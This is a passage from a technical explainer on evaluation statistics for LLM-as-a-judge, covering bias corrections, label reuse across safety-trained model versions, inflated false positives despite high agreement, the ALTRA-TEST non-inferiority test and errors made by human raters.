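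A judge that often agrees with human raters won't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. If 95% of answers are acceptable and a judge passes a random 95%, it will agree with the raters about 90% of the time, but its verdicts will contain no information about which answers are acceptable. This is a particular risk for rare, severe failures, such as a missing warning about a drug interaction, and for these J is far more informative than the agreement rate.

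### Labels from one version may not fit the other

Human labels are expensive, so a developer whose judge marks each version separately may want to measure the judge's errors on the original model and reuse them for the safety-trained one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this shortcut on two different models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both answered mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, and two other models judged whether each answer was correct. MMLU-Pro has an answer key, so Fiedler could compare every estimated difference in accuracy with the true one.

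These figures are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. "Shared" means that the correction used labels from only one of the models.

| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw judge | Rogan-Gladen, shared | Rogan-Gladen, separate | PPI++, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
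| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, but both judges scored Gemma about 4 points worse. The 95% intervals excluded zero, so a developer would have called the loss statistically significant. The shared correction made the error larger. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points better, but both judges scored it much worse. The shared correction again increased the error, moving one estimate to −33 points.

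The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's biology answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using separate labels for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the resulting Rogan-Gladen interval for Mistral Large ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ got the direction right but exaggerated the difference, and most of its intervals in biology did not contain the true value. Fiedler concludes that no method is reliable when J is this low.

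In the mathematics results, the judges' J values for the two models were close enough that the difference could have been chance, but reusing the labels still produced a false loss. Fiedler therefore treats a similar J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing labels. Comparing J values is also imprecise. With 100 good and 100 bad answers labelled for each version, and a judge that is right 80% of the time, the 95% interval for the difference in J is about ±0.16. Once a developer has enough labels to show that the error rates match, sharing labels would save little further labelling.

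Two versions of one model are more alike than Gemma and Qwen, but a judge may still miss more errors in the safety-trained version's answers, where they appear among caveats. In an invented example, the original model gives good answers to 80% of prompts and the safety-trained model to 75%. The judge correctly rates 90% of good answers from either model as good. It correctly rates 60% of the original model's bad answers as bad, but only 40% of the safety-trained model's.

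| | Original | Safety-trained | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of good answers | 80% | 75% | −5 points |
| Raw judge | 80% | 82.5% | +2.5 points |
| Corrected with the original model's error rates | 80% | 85% | +5 points |
| Corrected with each version's own error rates | 80% | 75% | −5 points |

The judge reports a small gain in place of the loss, and the borrowed correction doubles that gain.

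Pairwise comparisons partly avoid this problem, because every human label already covers an answer from each version. The problem returns if the developer reuses p and q from an earlier round of safety training. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested a similar shortcut for AI agents. Calibrating a judge on one agent and applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to another raised the average error in comparisons from 4.3 to 6.7 points. In 58% of cases, the correction was worse than leaving the judge's scores alone. The same restriction applies in medical statistics. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the correction needs unbiased estimates of the test's accuracy in the application at hand.

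### High agreement does not replace the correction

Researchers often label a small sample, report good agreement between judge and raters, and then run ordinary tests on the judge's scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that this can produce many false findings. It also presents evalstats, a software package that applies prediction-powered inference to common statistical tests.

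In Arawjo's simulations, judges and people marked answers whose true average quality was the same, so every significant difference was a false positive. For marks on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several standard measures, a range that researchers usually call almost perfect. The rate returned to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. The corrected tests stayed close to 5% throughout.

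The likely reason is that a judge can have very little random error and still be slightly biased. Its marks agree closely with human marks, but with so little noise, the bias can easily show up in a test as a difference between models. In a non-inferiority test, a bias towards the safety-trained model would instead produce a false pass.

One of Arawjo's examples uses 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters had given similar scores across the topics (p = 0.47). Six language models also marked the essays, and their average marks agreed with the raters' scores with a kappa of 0.66 on a sample of 30 essays per topic. An ordinary test on the models' marks showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019). After correction with the raters' scores for the 120 sampled essays, the p-value was 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples of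 labels, 5% gave a false positive.

A second example is closer to a before-and-after claim, although its data are synthetic. A developer adds instructions that make a model's feedback plainer and shorter, and a judge scores the old and new versions of 60 pieces of feedback out of 25. The new version scores 0.08 points lower, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to +0.98, so the developer sees no difference. The new feedback is actually 1.5 points better, but the judge's bias toward longer feedback cancelled the gain. With human scores for 15 pieces in each version, the corrected estimate is +1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The result depends on which pieces people label. When those pieces were drawn at random, the correction reversed the verdict in about 63% of draws.

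Arawjo recommends correcting every result, however well the judge agrees with the raters, and gives thresholds for deciding whether the judge is worth using. If the squared correlation between judge and raters is at least 0.4, each human label is as useful as about one and a half labels without the judge. Below 0.2, the judge adds almost nothing. The invented judge, with a J of 0.6, has a squared correlation of 0.36, just below the 0.4 threshold.

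The recommended minimum of 30 labels per version is for detecting fairly large effects. With 30 labels, a win rate has a standard error of about 9 points, which is too large to test a 3-point margin. Small samples can also make a judge look perfect. If the judge matches all 30 labels, prediction-powered inference treats it as error-free. Arawjo therefore suggests adding two imaginary labelled items per version, on which the judge errs once in each direction, and disclosing them.

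### Whether a judge can stand in for a rater

A developer might hope to show once that the judge is as good as a person and then stop using human labels. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a non-inferiority test for this. For each item, the test draws three human labels, replaces one with the language model's, and measures agreement within the all-human panel and within the mixed panel. It repeats this over many random resamples of the items. The model passes if the mixed panels' agreement is no more than a set margin below the all-human panels'. The default margin is 10% of the human disagreement. Unlike earlier tests, the test doesn't require the same people to label every item.

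Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. In the main results, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). Letting each model use the best of up to five prompting methods raised this to 95 (47%), although picking the best result afterwards makes passing easier. All the models passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set of texts about persuasion. For models that passed with 300 items, about 100 items were often enough.

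One dataset had known correct labels, so it could be used to check the test itself. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least as accurate as the average human, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test is harder to interpret for preferences between answers, because people often disagree about them. On most of the datasets where people chose between generated outputs, human agreement was below 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When agreement is that low, replacing a human rater with a bad judge barely lowers it. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

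Passing the test also doesn't show that a judge is unbiased between the two versions of a model. The test measures average agreement, and a judge could match a typical rater overall while being 10 points more accurate when the original model's answer is better. The developer would still need to correct the judge's win rate. A pass is better evidence for using the judge as one member of a labelling panel.

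### When people are wrong too

The corrections adjust the judge's win rate to agree with the human labels, so any errors in the labels remain in the result. Whether disagreement among raters counts as error depends on the claim. Some users like a chatty answer and others want a short one, so if the claim is about what users prefer, each vote is a valid observation and a random sample of single votes gives the right average. If the claim is about which answer is medically correct, a rater who picks the wrong one has made a mistake.

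Random mistakes by raters shrink the measured loss, just as a judge's do. If raters make independent errors at the same rate, the developer can estimate that rate by having two people label the same pairs. Let h now be a rater's accuracy and A the share of pairs on which the two agree. Then

2h − 1 = √(2A − 1)

If two raters agree on 75% of pairs, each is right about 85% of the time (h ≈ 0.85), and 2h − 1 is about 0.71. A true 3-point loss would appear as 2.1 points in their votes, and a test with human labels alone would need about 3,440 labels instead of 1,720. The raters' mistakes would also lower the judge's measured J from 0.6 to about 0.42, so using the judge would save fewer labels.

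Adding prompts is usually more efficient than collecting several human votes on each prompt, just as it is usually more efficient than collecting repeated verdicts from a judge. If each prompt gets only one vote, the developer has to tighten the margin to allow for the raters' mistakes.

More votes don't help if the raters lack the necessary knowledge. A crowd of non-specialists may consistently prefer a fluent answer that gives the wrong drug dose. Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply to any cheap substitute for the true labels, including poorly instructed crowdworkers. A developer could therefore treat crowdworkers as another imperfect judge and have specialists label a random sample to correct them. Arawjo makes a similar suggestion and adds that crowdworkers increasingly use AI without permission. If a rater pastes the answers into a language model and copies its choice,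 the "human" label may repeat the judge's error.

Errors that people and the judge both miss are the most serious problem, because comparing their verdicts doesn't reveal them. Suppose safety training introduces a subtle mistake into 6% of answers, and both the raters and the judge overlook it and choose on style. The gap between their verdicts is zero, so the correction changes nothing. If the two versions are otherwise equal, the safety-trained model's estimated win rate will stay near 50%, although fully informed raters would give 47%. Feng and colleagues caution that this kind of test certifies a model relative to the human labels it uses, including their biases.

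The developer can test the raters the same way as the judge, by mixing answers with planted errors into their work. If specialists notice 90% of the missing drug interactions and general raters notice 40%, the general raters' labels can't support a claim about medical completeness. Raters will notice more errors if they have reference answers, more time and the freedom to look things up. Medicine has a similar problem when no test for a disease is fully reliable. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* covers estimation without such a "gold standard". Similar models could treat the better answer as unknown and estimate the errors of the raters and the judge together. These models need extra assumptions, often that different raters' mistakes are independent, which is false when everyone overlooks the same error.
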